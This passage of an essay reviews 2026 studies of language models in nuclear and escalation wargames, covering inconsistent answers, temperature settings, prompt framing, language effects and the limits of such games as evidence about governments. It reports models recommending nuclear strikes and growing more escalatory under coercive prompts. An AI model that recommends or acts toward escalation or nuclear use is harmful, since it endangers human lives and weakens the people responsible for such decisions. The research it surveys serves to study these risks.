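The benchmark also measured something close to the unpredictability that A's president is claiming. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Some of the disagreements were small, such as one between threatening conventional force and using it. Still, a government relying on such a model often couldn't be sure what the model would recommend next time.

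But the owner can control part of this variation. The researchers ran the models at a "temperature" of 1, a setting that lets a model pick among likely words partly at random. An owner can usually lower the temperature to make the answers more consistent. If A leaves it high, A has chosen the added randomness and can reverse that choice in seconds.

Other influences are harder to foresee. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a ten-round game in which launching was always the winning choice. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt emphasised coercion and less so when it emphasised law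 and self-determination. A's software might therefore behave differently after a routine change to its instructions.

Clear communication seems to help models avoid war. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), letting the players send public messages reduced the frequency of conflict to 42.5 per cent. The players could use the messages to reassure each other, which a claim to be unpredictable makes harder.

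It is easy to mistake the effects of a game's rules for the psychology of its players. *Age of LLM* (2026) presents a strategy game in which most matches ended with a nuclear launch. It first described this as a failure of deterrence, but withdrew that description after concluding that the game's mechanics largely explained the result. The same caution applies to Payne's scoring rules.

Even a well-designed game between models is poor evidence about governments. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such a game produces data about language models, while the purpose of wargames is to study human judgement. They suspect that models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use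 nuclear weapons. If so, a model that describes its own unpredictability as an advantage may be repeating Schelling, so its output is not independent evidence that he was right.

Results also change with the simulation's design. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations that supplied a model with military doctrine, historical cases and detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and it usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people, which gives some reason to trust the pattern, but the two sources weren't fully independent because he had also given the model insights from wargames.

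Games between models are more useful for judging a particular machine. If A has built its drones' software on a commercial model, B may be able to buy the same model and run it through thousands of simulated landings and retreats. B wouldn't know A's exact instructions, and small changes to them can matter, but it could roughly estimate how often the model attacks and whether it attacks less when ships turn back. The president might be right that the software's next move is as unpredictable as the next spin of a roulette wheel, but B could still estimate the odds of an attack.
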